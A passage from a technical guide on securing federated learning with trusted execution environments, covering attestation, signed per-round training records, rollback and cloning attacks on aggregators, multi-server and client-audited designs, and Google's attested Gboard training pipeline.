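The hospital still needs the company's certificate to know whose machine it has reached, and the federation should also include the aggregator's hostname in the measured configuration. A copy of the image would have the same hostname, so a cautious hospital may also want proof of who owns the hardware. *TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes such proof as a defence against diversion and relays. A list of approved chip identifiers could serve a similar purpose, but Sardar and colleagues ask how a client would learn which identifiers are legitimate. In a rented cloud, the provider would have to supply them.

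Federations that use SGX have a further gap. An enclave protects only part of a program, and an ordinary application calls it from outside. If someone alters that application, it can tamper with the enclave's inputs and outputs while the enclave's evidence stays valid. *PRA-TLS* (Sasaki, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) extends RA-TLS to cover the application as well. A background program measures the application's code when the system is set up and again when the application calls the enclave. A separate security chip, the TPM, signs the measurements, and the enclave proceeds only if they match the expected values.

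To get this, the parties must trust the computer's firmware, its Linux kernel and the background program, although SGX was designed so that they would not have to trust most of these. Sasaki and colleagues exclude attacks that exploit flaws in these components. That assumption may suit a server run by a trusted organisation, but it is a weak basis for protecting the company's weights from a hospital's own administrators. A CVM avoids the problem by enclosing the application too.

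### Questions to ask about the connection

Before the first round, the hospitals and the company can put these questions to whoever built the federation's network software:

1. Where does the TLS connection end? If a gateway decrypts it, a second encrypted layer has to continue into the TEE.
2. Which value from this particular connection does the evidence contain, and which program compares it? A nonce alone shows that the evidence is recent.
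3. Can any data leave before the check finishes? The parties can test this with an aggregator that sends no evidence, and watch whether the client transmits anything.
4. Which stolen key would let another machine take the aggregator's place, and for how long would it work?
5. Does the aggregator check the hospitals' machines as strictly before it sends them the weights?
6. What identifies the machine's owner, apart from the measurement?
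7. When does the check happen again? A connection that stays open for all ten rounds, or resumes after an interruption, may still depend on evidence from the first day.

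## Recording what each participant did in every training round

Suppose the company's key broker has checked all four hospitals' machines, the hospitals have checked the aggregator, and every connection ends inside the right TEE. Then, in round seven, one hospital's machine sends an update without the privacy noise the parties agreed on. The start-up checks cannot reveal this, because the measurement covers the programs the machine loaded before round one, and those programs haven't changed.

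This can happen in several ways. FLARE keeps each site's privacy settings on a drive that the measurement does not cover, so a mistake in those settings might weaken the noise or turn it off. An attacker might exploit a bug in the running program. Guo and colleagues also describe a data owner who steals a TLS session key from their own TEE through a side channel, an indirect leak such as the timing of memory accesses. That data owner could then send any update from any computer, and the aggregator would accept it as if it came from the attested machine.

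A hospital may even have a reason to skip the noise. Ge, Qu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards TEE-Certified DP* that noise makes a model less accurate, which tempts whoever trains it to leave the noise out and still claim the protection. They discuss a company training on its users' data, but a hospital that will use the finished model has the same incentive. Its patients would lose protection and could not check whether the noise had been added.

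Data cleaning has the same gap. If the parties agreed to remove scans that show a patient's name, a matching measurement shows that the cleaning program was on the disk, but not that anyone ran it on the scans used for training.

Runtime attestation fills this gap by having the machines produce signed evidence during training. The most complete design is ExclaveFL, which Guo and colleagues also published as VerifiableFL. *SoK* (Rizzini, Esposito and colleagues, 2026), a survey of verifiable federated learning, compares 13 systems and rates only ExclaveFL as fully covering the data, the training and the aggregation.

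### Protecting the computation without keeping it secret

Guo and colleagues argue that for training records to be trustworthy, a TEE only has to stop outsiders from changing its contents, not from reading them. Researchers have repeatedly found ways to read secrets from TEE memory, and if the evidence depends on one of those secrets, anyone who steals the secret can forge the evidence.

Their alternative is the exclave, an environment that protects only integrity. The hardware stops the machine's operator from changing the code or data inside, even if the operator reads all of it. The only secret is the evidence-signing key, which stays in a separate security processor where the machine's software cannot reach it.

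AMD's SEV-SNP already keeps its signing key in a security processor. But each CVM also holds a secret key that protects its messages to that processor, and someone who stole this key could interfere with the CVM's requests for evidence. Guo and colleagues propose replacing the key with a page of memory that only the exclave and the security processor can access. The change is small, but outsiders cannot make it because it affects AMD's proprietary firmware.

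The prototype therefore imitates the proposed hardware with a virtual TPM, a software version of the security chip found in many computers. The virtual TPM runs inside the same CVM as the training program, at a higher privilege level, and AMD's processor certifies its signing key at launch. Guo and colleagues call the resulting guarantees slightly weaker, but the weakness is important. The virtual TPM's key is in the CVM's memory, so an attacker who could read that memory might steal the key and sign false records. Exclaves are meant to withstand this kind of attack.

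### Ten records for one round

ExclaveFL divides a round into tasks and runs each task in its own exclave. Each hospital has a training task and a noise task. The aggregator has one task that averages the updates and another that turns the average into the next global model. The rest of the framework (FLARE in the prototype) runs outside the exclaves. The parties don't have to trust it, because any data it altered between tasks would no longer match the records.

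After each task, the exclave produces a runtime attestation record, which lists a hash of every input and output. The security processor signs a hash of this list together with the measurement $m$ of the task's code:

$$\sigma = \mathrm{Sign}_{sk}\big(m,\; H(\text{inputs},\, \text{outputs})\big)$$

A valid record proves that this code turned these inputs into these outputs at least once.

With four hospitals, each round produces ten records: four for training, four for noise, and one each for aggregation and the model update. The table shows round seven for hospital 2, using made-up hashes shortened to four characters.

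| Record | Inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Training at hospital 2 | Global model `e41a`, dataset `77d0` | Update `5c1e` |
| Noise at hospital 2 | Update `5c1e` | Noisy update `b802` |
| Aggregation | Noisy updates `90f3`, `b802`, `2d6a`, `c157` | Average `04be` |
| Model update | Average `04be` | Global model `f96c` |

An auditor can join the records into a graph. Two records $x$ and $y$ are linked if an output of $x$ is also an input of $y$:

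$$\text{out}(x) \cap \text{in}(y) \neq \emptyset$$

Hospital 2's training and noise records both contain `5c1e`, so the auditor links them. The training record also contains `e41a`, the output of round six's model update. In round eight, all four training records should contain `f96c`.

Round seven therefore has nine links between its own records and four back to round six. Ten rounds give 100 records and 126 links, which trace the finished model back to the four datasets. The links also tie each update to its round, so if hospital 2 resubmitted its noisy update from round six, the aggregation record would lead back to the wrong global model.

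The parties send their records to a storage service that they don't have to trust. If the service alters a record, the signature on that record becomes invalid, and if it deletes one, the records before and after it no longer link together.

### Committing to a dataset

The value `77d0` in the table is a dataset commitment, which fixes the hospital's training data without revealing it. Before training, the hospital packs its scans into a read-only disk protected by dm-verity, the Linux feature that reduces a disk to one root hash. ExclaveFL combines the root hash with a random value called a salt. Without the salt, someone who suspected the hospital of using a particular dataset could hash that dataset and compare the result with the commitment.

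Every training record includes the commitment, and dm-verity stops the hospital from quietly replacing a few scans while keeping the same one.

A record can also show that the hospital cleaned its data. The cleaning task runs before training and produces a record whose output is the commitment to the cleaned dataset. If the same commitment appears in the training records, the auditor can tell, without seeing any scans, that the hospital trained on data that had been through the approved cleaning program. Guo and colleagues tested this with a small language model that removed abusive passages from Wikipedia text. Cleaning took 257 seconds for each data owner's share and added 2 percent to GPT-2's training time.

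If a patient withdraws consent after round four, the hospital may have to delete their scans and create a new disk with a new commitment, which looks the same as a forbidden swap. Rizzini and colleagues list such deletion requests among the challenges for auditing committed data. The five parties could require the hospital to announce the change, run the cleaning task again and have the others approve the new commitment before the next round.

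### How an auditor finds a skipped step

The auditor can be one of the hospitals, a regulator or a customer who wants to know how the company trained the model. The auditor first verifies every signature and discards the records that fail, then builds the graph and looks for five kinds of deviation.

| Deviation | What the auditor finds |
|---|---|
| Someone changed a task's code | A measurement that is not on the approved list |
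| Someone altered data between two tasks | An input that does not match any task's output |
| A hospital skipped the noise, or the aggregator left out a hospital | Missing records, or links between the wrong tasks |
| A hospital changed its dataset during training | A different commitment in a later round |
| A hospital trained on uncleaned data | A commitment that the cleaning task did not produce |

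Suppose hospital 2 skips the noise step in round seven and sends the aggregator the update `5c1e` instead of `b802`. The aggregation record then lists `5c1e` among its inputs. An auditor who looked only for broken links would find nothing wrong, because all the signatures are valid, all the code is approved, and every input matches some task's output.

But the graph has the wrong shape. Round seven has nine records instead of ten, and a link runs directly from hospital 2's training record to the aggregation record. If the hospital had run the noise task but sent the original update anyway, there would be ten records, but no later task would have used `b802`. The parties therefore have to write down the expected shape before training starts so that the auditor can compare the graph with it.

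Weakened noise is harder to find because the shape stays the same. If the hospital changes the noise program, the measurement changes too. But if the program reads the amount of noise from a settings file, the auditor can detect a change only when the measured code includes that file or the record lists its hash as an input. A federation that uses FLARE should therefore move the noise settings into the measured image or add them to the record.

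Now suppose hospital 3 swaps its dataset. Its training records contain the commitment `3ab7` for six rounds and `d20f` in round seven. The graph again has no broken links, and this time its shape is also correct, so the auditor finds the swap by comparing hospital 3's commitments across rounds. If the parties required cleaning, the auditor also notices that no cleaning record has `d20f` as its output.

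### What the records cost

Guo and colleagues tested the prototype in Microsoft's cloud with four clients, ten rounds and six models. They compared its training speed with that of FLARE on unprotected machines and FLARE with each client and the server in an ordinary CVM. The table shows how much slower training was than on the unprotected machines.

| Model | Task | ExclaveFL | Ordinary CVMs |
|---|---|---|---|
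| DistilGPT2 | Predicting text | 6% | 1% |
| GPT-2 | Predicting text | Under 10% | Under 4% |
| MobileBERT | Finding disease names in text | 5% | 4% |
| BERT | Finding disease names in text | 9% | 4% |
| VGG9 | Classifying images | 9% | 4% |
| LeNet | Classifying images | 11% | 7% |

Signing takes little of this time. The virtual TPM takes about 4 milliseconds to create and sign a report, and hashing a gigabyte of data takes about 0.7 seconds. Moving the model between tasks takes longer, because each task has its own CVM. In the GPT-2 test, coordination and communication took 17 percent of the total time.

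ExclaveFL also used more virtual machines, with 15 for its four clients and aggregator compared with five in the ordinary CVM set-up. Each hospital would have to run three: one for the FLARE client, one for training and one for noise.

The integrity-protected disk had 62 percent lower throughput than an ordinary one when reading data in sequence. This had little effect on training speed in these tests, but the datasets were small. The image models, for instance, used pictures only 32 pixels wide. A hospital that reads large three-dimensional scans from disk in every round could lose more time.

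The models were also small, the largest being GPT-2 with 124 million parameters. Communication time grows in proportion to model size, and in the worst case the time for the noise method grows with the square of model size. The results are therefore weak evidence about models with billions of parameters.

Auditing takes few resources by comparison. For 100 clients and 1,000 rounds, an ordinary virtual machine with four processors took 19 seconds to verify the signatures and build the graph. The records took up 162 megabytes. Guo and colleagues generated these records artificially instead of running such a large federation. The 19 seconds also exclude deciding which measurements and graph shape to accept.

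With ten clients and ten rounds, the same steps took 29 milliseconds, so the five parties could audit after every round instead of only at the end. They would catch hospital 2 before round eight, although its unprotected update would already have reached the aggregator.

### What a complete set of records leaves open

The records let an auditor detect a deviation, but they don't prevent it. A hospital can also switch off its machine or withhold its records, and then nobody can verify how the model was trained. Guo and colleagues accept this limitation and require only that any claim that passes the audit be true. The parties' contract should therefore treat a missing record as a failed check, because otherwise a hospital that had cheated would have a reason to withhold its records.

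The records also don't keep anything secret. An exclave's operator may read everything inside it, so exclaves alone would expose the company's weights to the hospitals and each hospital's update to whoever runs the aggregator. The hospitals therefore have good reason to add noise to their updates before sending them. But in the New York agricultural trial, noise added on the farms reduced accuracy much more than noise added inside a verified server.

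The company in the example needs to keep its weights secret, so the five parties should run these tasks inside CVMs, as the prototype does. They would then have both protections. If AMD made the proposed firmware change, an attacker who read a CVM's memory could steal the weights but not forge the records.

The records also cannot show that the original data were genuine, since a hospital that committed to fabricated scans would still produce a flawless graph. A record proves only that a task ran at least once, so a hospital could run the noise task several times and send whichever result it preferred.

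An audit may happen years after training, for example if a regulator investigates a faulty diagnosis. Rizzini and colleagues warn that TEE evidence depends on services run by the chip makers and on certificates that change over time. The parties should save the certificates and the approved measurements with the records, so an auditor can still verify the signatures if AMD's service has changed.

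### Recording the steps inside the training program

ExclaveFL's records describe a task's inputs and outputs. They would not reveal an attacker who exploited a bug in the training program while it was running. In *Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025) describe Sentinel, a system that looks for this kind of attack. They designed it for small devices, such as drones and remote sensors, in hostile places.

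Sentinel uses Arm's TrustZone, which divides a processor into a normal part and a secure part. The model trains in the normal part while a small recorder runs in the secure part. The developer first adds instructions to the training code that report two things to the recorder:

- **Control flow:** the order in which the program's functions call each other and return. An attacker who redirected the program to a malicious training routine would change this order.
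- **Key variables:** the values that determine the result. The dataset, learning rate and batch size must stay fixed during training. The weights, gradients and loss may change, but only through the expected steps.

Each round, the server sends device $i$ the current model and a new nonce $ch_i$. When training ends, the recorder signs the control flow $CF_i$, the key variables $CV_i$, the update $\delta_i$ and the nonce:

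$$\sigma_i = \mathrm{Sign}_{sk_i}\big(H(CF_i,\, CV_i,\, \delta_i,\, ch_i)\big)$$

Before averaging the updates into the model, the server compares the recorded steps with the expected ones and rejects any update that fails this check.

Zhang and colleagues tested Sentinel in a federation of 100 clients that trained on two sets of small images for 30 rounds. In one group of attacks, compromised clients tried to make the model misclassify any image that contained a hidden trigger. None of these attacks worked against Sentinel. The model misclassified at least 97.8 percent of the images with a trigger under Krum, an established method that filters out unusual updates, and between 0.1 and 49.5 percent under another method, FLTrust.

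Sentinel's perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because the attacks either redirected the program or replaced its update, and the recorder is built to detect those changes. Sentinel also did not always keep the highest accuracy under attacks meant only to make the model worse, although Zhang and colleagues write that it did. In one of their tests on the CIFAR-10 images, three other defences reached 68.3 to 68.5 percent accuracy, compared with Sentinel's 67.2 percent.

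On a Raspberry Pi, recording slowed training by about 9 to 20 percent and increased memory use by less than 1 percent. The largest report was 119 kilobytes, and the server verified each one in under 7 milliseconds. These figures are for a single pass over at most 256 examples. Report size grows roughly in proportion to the number of examples, so a pass over 4,000 scans might produce about 2 megabytes, which a hospital could easily send.

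Sentinel's assumptions fit the hospitals less well. It assumes that the privileged software managing the device's memory can be trusted, but a hospital's own administrators could change that software. It also assumes that the server's owner can be trusted, and it does not fully defend against physical attacks. These assumptions suit an organisation that owns all the devices and worries about intruders, but the company in the example worries about the people who run the machines. Sentinel also records only local training, so the hospitals would learn nothing about the aggregator.

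The two approaches could complement each other. ExclaveFL would show that a hospital's update came from the committed dataset and went through the noise task, while a recorder like Sentinel's could detect tampering within the training task. Someone would first have to build such a recorder for AMD servers with GPUs.

### Checking training on ordinary GPUs or without a TEE

ExclaveFL's GPU tests used NVIDIA H100s. Many hospitals have older GPUs without TEE support, and training on a CPU alone is slow. Ge and colleagues found that training language models entirely inside a CPU's TEE took eight to nine times as long as ordinary GPU training with noise.

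One proposed design keeps the model and the noise generation inside the processor's TEE while an unprotected GPU does the heavy calculations. The TEE repeats a random selection of the GPU's work to check it. This added 4.4 to 14.9 percent to the training time for language models. The spot checks are very likely to detect a trainer who cheats often, but they can miss occasional cheating. The GPU handles the model and the data without protection, so this design would not hide the company's weights from a hospital.

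Zero-knowledge proofs do not need trusted hardware. They let a hospital prove mathematically that it trained as agreed, without revealing its data. *Falafel* (Bontekoe, Bootsma and colleagues, 2026) presents a modular scheme for producing such proofs in federated learning. Anyone can verify these proofs, so an auditor would not depend on a chip maker's keys.

Producing the proofs takes a lot of computation. Ge and colleagues report that earlier schemes could make training more than 1,000 times slower, even for models with only ten million parameters. Rizzini and colleagues cite work that extends the proofs to large language models by training only a small set of added weights. That could suit a company adapting an existing model, but the hospitals in the example train all of the weights, so signed records are more practical for them.

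## Keeping the aggregator from repeating or skewing a round

A signed record proves that the aggregator ran a task at least once, but not that it ran the task only once or received every hospital's update. Attestation can't prove these things either, because a TEE depends on the computer around it for network messages, storage and power. The aggregator's host is whoever controls that computer, which in the example is in the cloud provider's data centre.

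### What the host still controls

The host carries every message between the hospitals and the TEE. Encryption prevents the host from reading or forging an update, but the host can still delay or discard one. The approved program cannot distinguish a discarded update from one that a hospital never sent because its connection was broken.

The host can also restart the TEE. This erases the program's memory, so the aggregator has to save the current model and round number on a disk that the host controls. It encrypts this saved state in a way that reveals any change, which is known as sealing. However, *Chimera* (2026), a paper on recovering TEE-based systems after crashes, explains that sealing doesn't show whether the state is the newest one. In a rollback, the host puts back an older copy, such as the one from the end of round six. The aggregator decrypts it, finds no error and runs round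 seven again. It would still pass attestation, because its program hasn't changed.

A host can cause similar trouble without any old data by running two copies of the program at once. *The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications* (Briongos, Karame and colleagues, 2026) found 14 of 72 SGX designs vulnerable to this. Three of the 14 used counters that prevented rollback, and seven saved no state. None of the 14 was a machine-learning system, but the problem could affect an aggregator too. The host could connect three hospitals to one copy and a fourth to the other, so that the second copy's average would contain only the fourth hospital's update.

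### Why one round must give one result

Suppose the hospitals hold equal amounts of data, and follow a single weight of the model through round seven. The four hospitals change it by 2, 4, 6 and 8 thousandths. The sum is 20 and the average is 5. The host then rolls the aggregator back and repeats the round without hospital 4, which gives a sum of 12 and an average of 4. Anyone who sees both results can subtract:

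$$20 - 12 = 8, \qquad (4 \times 5) - (3 \times 4) = 8$$

The answer is hospital 4's change. The same subtraction works for every weight, so anyone who has both averages can recover the whole update that the TEE was protecting, even though each average looked harmless by itself.

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) show in *DIST-FL* that other ways of combining updates can leak too. Krum, for example, picks one participant's update as the result, so repeating the round with a participant missing can reveal whose update it picked. The researchers also reviewed five earlier designs with TEEs on the server and judged four vulnerable to repeated rounds. Three of those four assume the server's operator follows the rules, so they never claimed to prevent such repeats.

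The danger also depends on who sees the results. If only the aggregator runs in a TEE, the averaged model is unprotected when it leaves the TEE after each round. In the example, with TEEs at both ends, the company sees only the finished model, but repeating round ten could give it two finished models to compare.

Adding noise inside the aggregator doesn't solve the problem. If the program draws fresh noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ each time, averaging $m$ runs of the same round reduces it to

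$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{m}}$$

so a hundred runs leave a tenth of the noise. If the program reuses the same noise, the noise cancels out in the subtraction. Google's system for phones therefore lets a restarted server resume only from a state saved at or after its last released result, according to Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward provably private learning from federated data*.

A small federation can rule out the three-hospital result by having the measured program require all four updates. The host could still repeat a round and average out the fresh noise, and one broken connection would halt training. *Securing Secure Aggregation* (2021) describes a related leak that a fixed list of participants helps with. When participants change between rounds, someone may be able to reconstruct an individual's contribution by combining results from several rounds, even if each round releases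 only one result. For example, if hospital 4 missed round eight and the others' updates had barely changed since round seven, the difference between the two sums would be close to hospital 4's update.

### How missing updates skew the model

A host can also discard updates to influence what the model learns. If hospital 4 is the only one that treats children and the host discards all its updates, the model learns only from adults' scans.

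Wu and colleagues tested this with CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In one test, the host let only 20 clients contribute to each round instead of 50. In another, it excluded the clients that had pictures of trucks.

| What the host did | Accuracy measured on | One TEE server | DIST-FL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced the number of clients | All images | 72% | 86.6% |
| Excluded clients with trucks | Trucks only | 12.5% | 84.0% |

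Random guessing among ten classes would be right 10 percent of the time, so the single server's model had learned almost nothing about trucks. This could be easy to miss, because trucks are a tenth of the test images and a fall from 84 to 12.5 percent on them would lower overall accuracy by only about seven points. However, the test made the host's task easier by telling it which clients had trucks.

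When millions of phones are available, the server's operator can choose who takes part, so it may not need to discard anything. Jiang, Ye and colleagues (2024) point out in *Lotto* that a round typically uses a few hundred phones, so even if 99 percent of 100,000 phones are honest, the 1,000 dishonest ones are enough to fill it. If a single honest phone joined them, they could work out its update, just as three hospitals could work out the fourth's. In Lotto, each phone makes a random draw to decide whether it takes part, and others can verify the draw. This lengthened rounds by less than 10 percent.

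### A memory that the host cannot turn back

To reject an old state, the aggregator needs a source outside its own disk that records which state is newest. *CVM-Store* (Sommer, Misono and colleagues, 2026) explains that CVMs have no built-in counter for this, and reports that existing outside services take between 1 and 76 milliseconds to record each new state. That could slow a busy database, but a federation might record only one or two states per round, which would add less than two seconds over ten rounds.

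One such service is a ledger, a list that programs can add entries to but nobody can remove entries from. Angel, Basu and colleagues built one for cloud providers in *Nimble*. Small programs called endorsers, each in its own TEE, keep the ledger's newest entry in memory. When the aggregator restarts, it sends them a nonce, and they sign the nonce together with that entry, so the host cannot substitute an old answer. The endorsers also have no command to return to an earlier entry. An endorser that restarts loses its memory, so the service runs several and requires a quorum of them to sign.

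The provider can still switch off all the endorsers. Angel and colleagues accept this because a provider can always refuse to run a customer's program.

### Several servers instead of one

A ledger alone doesn't stop a host from discarding updates. DIST-FL therefore combines a ledger based on Nimble with several aggregation servers. It has $n = 2f + 1$ of them, each with a TEE, and tolerates dishonest hosts at up to $f$. With three servers, one host can be dishonest. A round has four steps:

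1. **Choosing participants.** One server leads the round. Its TEE draws a random number and records it on the ledger, and every server derives the same list of participants from it. The leader's host cannot repeat the draw until it gets a list it likes.
2. **Collecting updates.** The chosen clients train and send their encrypted updates to the servers.
3. **Comparing what arrived.** The leader sends the other servers a row of ones and zeros showing which updates it has. Each server replies with any updates the leader lacks and a confirmation. The leader's TEE can start aggregating only when $f+1$ servers, counting itself, have reported. Wu and colleagues call this proof of input.
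4. **Recording the result.** The leader's TEE combines the updates and adds the encrypted result to the ledger. The servers then retrieve the new model from there.

Suppose the four hospitals use three servers, and the leader's host discards hospital 4's update. The leader sends out the row 1110. A server with an honest host has all four updates, so it replies with the missing one. If the leader's host also blocks the replies, the leader has only its own report out of the two it needs, so the round stops without a result. The threshold works because at most $f$ hosts are dishonest, so any $f+1$ reports include at least one from a server with an honest host.

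Adding only the combined result to the ledger saves a lot of traffic, since with 50 clients and a 13-megabyte model, the servers would otherwise have to agree on about 650 megabytes of updates every round. Recording the result also protects against rollback. The host could make the leader compute a second result for round seven, but the ledger would already have an entry for that round, so the second result would stay encrypted.

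DIST-FL assumes that at least $f+1$ hosts are honest, that messages between honest parties arrive within seconds or minutes, and that the clients' identities are known. Its threat model excludes side channels, and it doesn't guarantee that training will finish.

A federation could easily break the assumption about honest hosts by renting all three servers from one cloud provider. Nimble's endorsers would still prevent rollback, because they don't rely on an honest provider. But proof of input would fail, because the provider could discard an update at all three servers. If the company and the four hospitals each hosted one server instead, proof of input would still work with two dishonest hosts.

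Wu and colleagues also suggest a faster mode in which the leader aggregates as soon as it has enough updates, though they acknowledge that it may miss some. A federation worried about skewed rounds should leave this mode off, because it gives the leader's host back much of its control over which updates count.

### What several servers cost

Wu and colleagues ran a prototype on 50 SGX cloud machines in three data centres in different cities. The same machines also simulated up to 3,400 clients, of which at most 50 trained in each round. The table compares DIST-FL with a single TEE server, with a version in which the servers agree on every individual update, and with multi-party computation, which hides the updates using only cryptography.

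| Method | Training time | Accuracy reached |
|---|---|---|
| One TEE server | 1,210 seconds | 84.2% |
| DIST-FL | 2,350 seconds | 84% |
| Agreement on every update | Stopped at 2,480 seconds | 33% |
| Multi-party computation | Stopped at 2,097 seconds | 39% |

DIST-FL processed about six times as many updates per second as the heavier alternatives. Training took almost twice as long as with a single server, so Wu and colleagues' claim that DIST-FL matches a single server's performance is true only of accuracy.

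Training continued with almost no visible effect when four of the system's nine servers crashed, none of them the leader. It paused for about a second when the leader crashed, and stopped when eight servers crashed.

The models were tiny, between 0.9 and 13.1 megabytes. GPT-2, the largest model in the ExclaveFL tests, would take up about 500 megabytes at four bytes per parameter. With the smallest model, multi-party computation, which doesn't require trust in any TEE, was slightly faster than DIST-FL. The prototype also used a different protocol, Damysus, to reach agreement between servers, so the timings don't measure how fast Nimble would be.

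### Letting clients audit the server

DIST-FL needs several independent hosts, which a company that trains on its own users' phones may not have. *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting*, by Takagi and Hasegawa of the Japanese internet company LY Corporation, describes a design with a single TEE server. Randomly chosen clients check that the server never uses the same state twice.

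The design is for DP-FTRL, a form of differentially private training. The server correlates the noise in each round with the noise in earlier rounds, which reduces the total amount needed. It therefore has to remember the earlier noise and who has taken part. If the server saves this information, its host can roll it back to an earlier state. If it doesn't, the operator can pretend that the server has crashed and restart training with the honest phones, while secretly finishing the old run with phones the operator controls. Because the operator knows what those phones sent, it can use the results to work out noise that also helped to protect the honest phones in earlier rounds.

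For each round, the TEE starts a new copy of a small program called the planner. The planner reads a chain of signed entries, one per round, which lists the past participants and names the current auditors. It checks that the phones the server has chosen are allowed to take part again. It picks the next auditors at random, so the operator cannot choose its own phones as auditors. Before it combines any updates, it needs signatures from a set number of the current auditors.

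Each auditor's phone makes three checks:

- The evidence comes from the approved planner in a genuine TEE.
- The chain is the one the phone accepted when training began.
- The phone has not already signed for this state of the chain.

If all three hold, the phone signs the planner's nonce. An honest phone signs only once for each state, so two copies of the planner that start from the same state have to compete for signatures. Let $A$ be the number of auditors, $a$ the number of dishonest ones, and $\tau$ the number of signatures each copy needs. The dishonest phones can sign for both copies, so both can succeed only if

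$$2\tau \le A + a$$

With 129 auditors and a threshold of 86, for example, two copies would need 172 signatures, so at least 43 auditors would have to be dishonest. If a tenth of all phones are dishonest, a random group of 129 contains about 13. The round can still finish with up to 43 auditors offline.

Takagi and Hasegawa calculate that 129 auditors per round are enough if 10 percent of phones are dishonest and 10 percent drop out. With ten million phones, all available to audit, and 10,000 rounds, the chance that the operator ever gets two copies approved is then at most one in 100 million. So is the chance that missing auditors ever halt training. The design needs more auditors when fewer phones are available, because dishonest phones could make up a larger share of the candidates, up to 20 percent if only half of all phones are online.

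An auditor's phone receives about 5 kilobytes and sends 64 bytes. Over the whole training run, a phone would perform 0.13 audits on average, so most would never perform one. The trusted code is about 700 lines long, compared with 2,300 for Nimble, but the 700 lines exclude libraries and the code that combines the updates. Takagi and Hasegawa give no timings from real phones.

The most demanding assumption is that a trusted service can certify that no more than the assumed share of registered phones is dishonest. This is difficult if the operator can create accounts itself. Each phone also needs software to check the TEE's evidence. Takagi and Hasegawa suggest that phones could pass this job to an outside verifier such as Intel's, but they would have to trust that verifier too.

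Client auditing also does little to prevent skewed rounds, because the server still chooses which phones take part, as long as none contributes too often.

### Four hospitals or ten million phones

| | DIST-FL | Client auditing |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to be honest | The hosts of most servers | Most clients, such as 90 percent |
| Repeated rounds | The ledger accepts one result per round | Auditors approve one, with a tiny chance of failure |
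| Discarded updates | Another server supplies them | Not prevented |
| Main cost | Several TEE servers and almost twice the training time | One TEE server and about 5 kilobytes per audit |
| After a serious crash | Training stops if too many servers fail | A new planner resumes from the chain, but may lose a round's result |

Client auditing is more practical for an operator with millions of phones, because the phones outnumber any group of servers the operator could recruit and each phone does very little work. The operator could add self-selection like Lotto's to limit skewed rounds, although nobody has tested the two together.

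Four hospitals are too few for random sampling, but they can still use the rule of signing each state only once. Before every round, the aggregator would ask all four to sign the round number and a hash of its current state. Each hospital's own server would keep a list of what the hospital had signed, out of reach of the aggregator's host. If the aggregator needs all four signatures to run a round, two copies running the same round need eight. A single honest hospital is enough to prevent this, because it signs only once, so the four hospitals can supply at most seven signatures even if the other three sign twice.

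The approved program could also require all four updates. A discarded update would then stop the round instead of skewing it, and the hospitals would notice. Requiring every update is cheaper than running extra servers, and the hospitals have to be online for every round anyway. However, any one of them could halt training by disconnecting. With fifty hospitals, at least one would probably be offline in most rounds, so the extra servers of DIST-FL might be worth their cost.

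## A full case: phones that check the server's program before uploading

Gboard, Google's keyboard for Android phones, uses small language models to predict words and correct typing mistakes. In October 2026, Daly and colleagues announced a system for training these models in which each phone checks the server's software before uploading anything. Unlike most of the designs described so far, it is in production. It combines reference values, a key broker, a public log and protection against rollback.

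In Google's earlier system, phones trained the model themselves and uploaded gradients. A cryptographic protocol could hide each phone's gradient from the server, but the server added the noise for differential privacy, and nobody outside Google could verify that it did. *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) reports that Google launched more than thirty Gboard models whose privacy guarantees depended on the server adding this noise.

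In the new system, phones encrypt their training data and upload it to Google's servers, where TEEs do the training. Outsiders can now check how the server adds noise, but the data leaves the phone, which federated learning was originally meant to avoid.

### From the phone to the trained model

A phone that uploads on Monday can't get evidence from a training program that won't start until Saturday, and the phone may be switched off by then. Google therefore keeps a key service running in TEEs at all times. The phone checks the key service before uploading, and the key service checks the training program later.

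The phone first selects the training data it will send. It then downloads the key service's public encryption key, evidence about the service's software, and an access policy, which is a file that lists every program allowed to process the upload. Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues (2025), in *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use*, describe what the phone checks:

- The evidence comes from genuine TEE hardware.
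- The key service's software and the access policy both appear in a public transparency log.
- A chain of signatures links the encryption key to the logged software.

An independent nonprofit operates the log, according to *Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the design. The operator signs a proof for each entry, so the phone can check an entry without contacting the log.

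If everything passes, the phone encrypts its data $d$ with a fresh key $k$. It then encrypts, or "wraps", $k$ with the key service's public key $pk$, and ties the result to the access policy $P$:

$$c = \mathrm{Enc}_k(d), \qquad w = \mathrm{Wrap}_{pk}(k;\, P)$$

The phone uploads $c$, $w$ and $P$. If someone on the server replaces $P$ with a more permissive policy, $w$ no longer unwraps and the data stay encrypted. Relay attacks on attested TLS also become much less useful, because whichever machine the phone connects to receives only encrypted data, and the private key needed to decrypt it is inside the key service.

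When enough uploads have arrived, the operator starts a machine called the root, which runs in a TEE. The root sends its evidence to the key service, which releases the decryption keys only if the root's measurements match the policy. The root runs the training program and gives the heavy calculations to a group of worker machines, which also run in TEEs. Before sending a worker any data, the root compares the worker's evidence with the policy and sets up an encrypted channel. Google's experiments used as few as 14 machines.

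Ordinary software outside the TEEs moves the encrypted files and starts the machines. It never receives the keys, so phone owners don't have to trust it with their data.

A result leaves the TEEs unencrypted only where the training program explicitly releases it. The key service checks that the approved program is running, but it doesn't test whether the results are anonymous. Daly and colleagues leave anonymity to whoever writes the program. Their demonstration program, meant only to show how the interface works, adds a random whole number between −10 and 10 to a running total. If one person could add 100 to the total, that noise would not hide their contribution. The system would still run such a program if Google had signed and logged the policy containing it, so outsiders need to read the programs in the log.

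### What the access policy contains

The policy for a training job has these main fields:

| Field | Contents | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| `key` | The name of the job | Lets the key service record the job's progress, so that nobody can start it again from the beginning |
| `instances` | One or more permitted versions of the job | Lets Google prepare a new version without changing everything else |
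| `src_node_ids` | 0 for the phones' uploads, 1 for recovery files | Limits what the program may read |
| `dst_node_ids` | 1 for encrypted recovery files, 2 for unencrypted results | Limits what the program may write |
| `reference_values` | Expected measurements of the root's firmware, kernel, operating system and container, with a minimum AMD security version | Keeps the keys from a machine with altered or outdated software |
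| `program` | The full text of the training program, in Python | Prevents the root from running any other program |
| `worker_reference_values` | The same kinds of measurement for the workers | Prevents the root from sending data to an altered worker |

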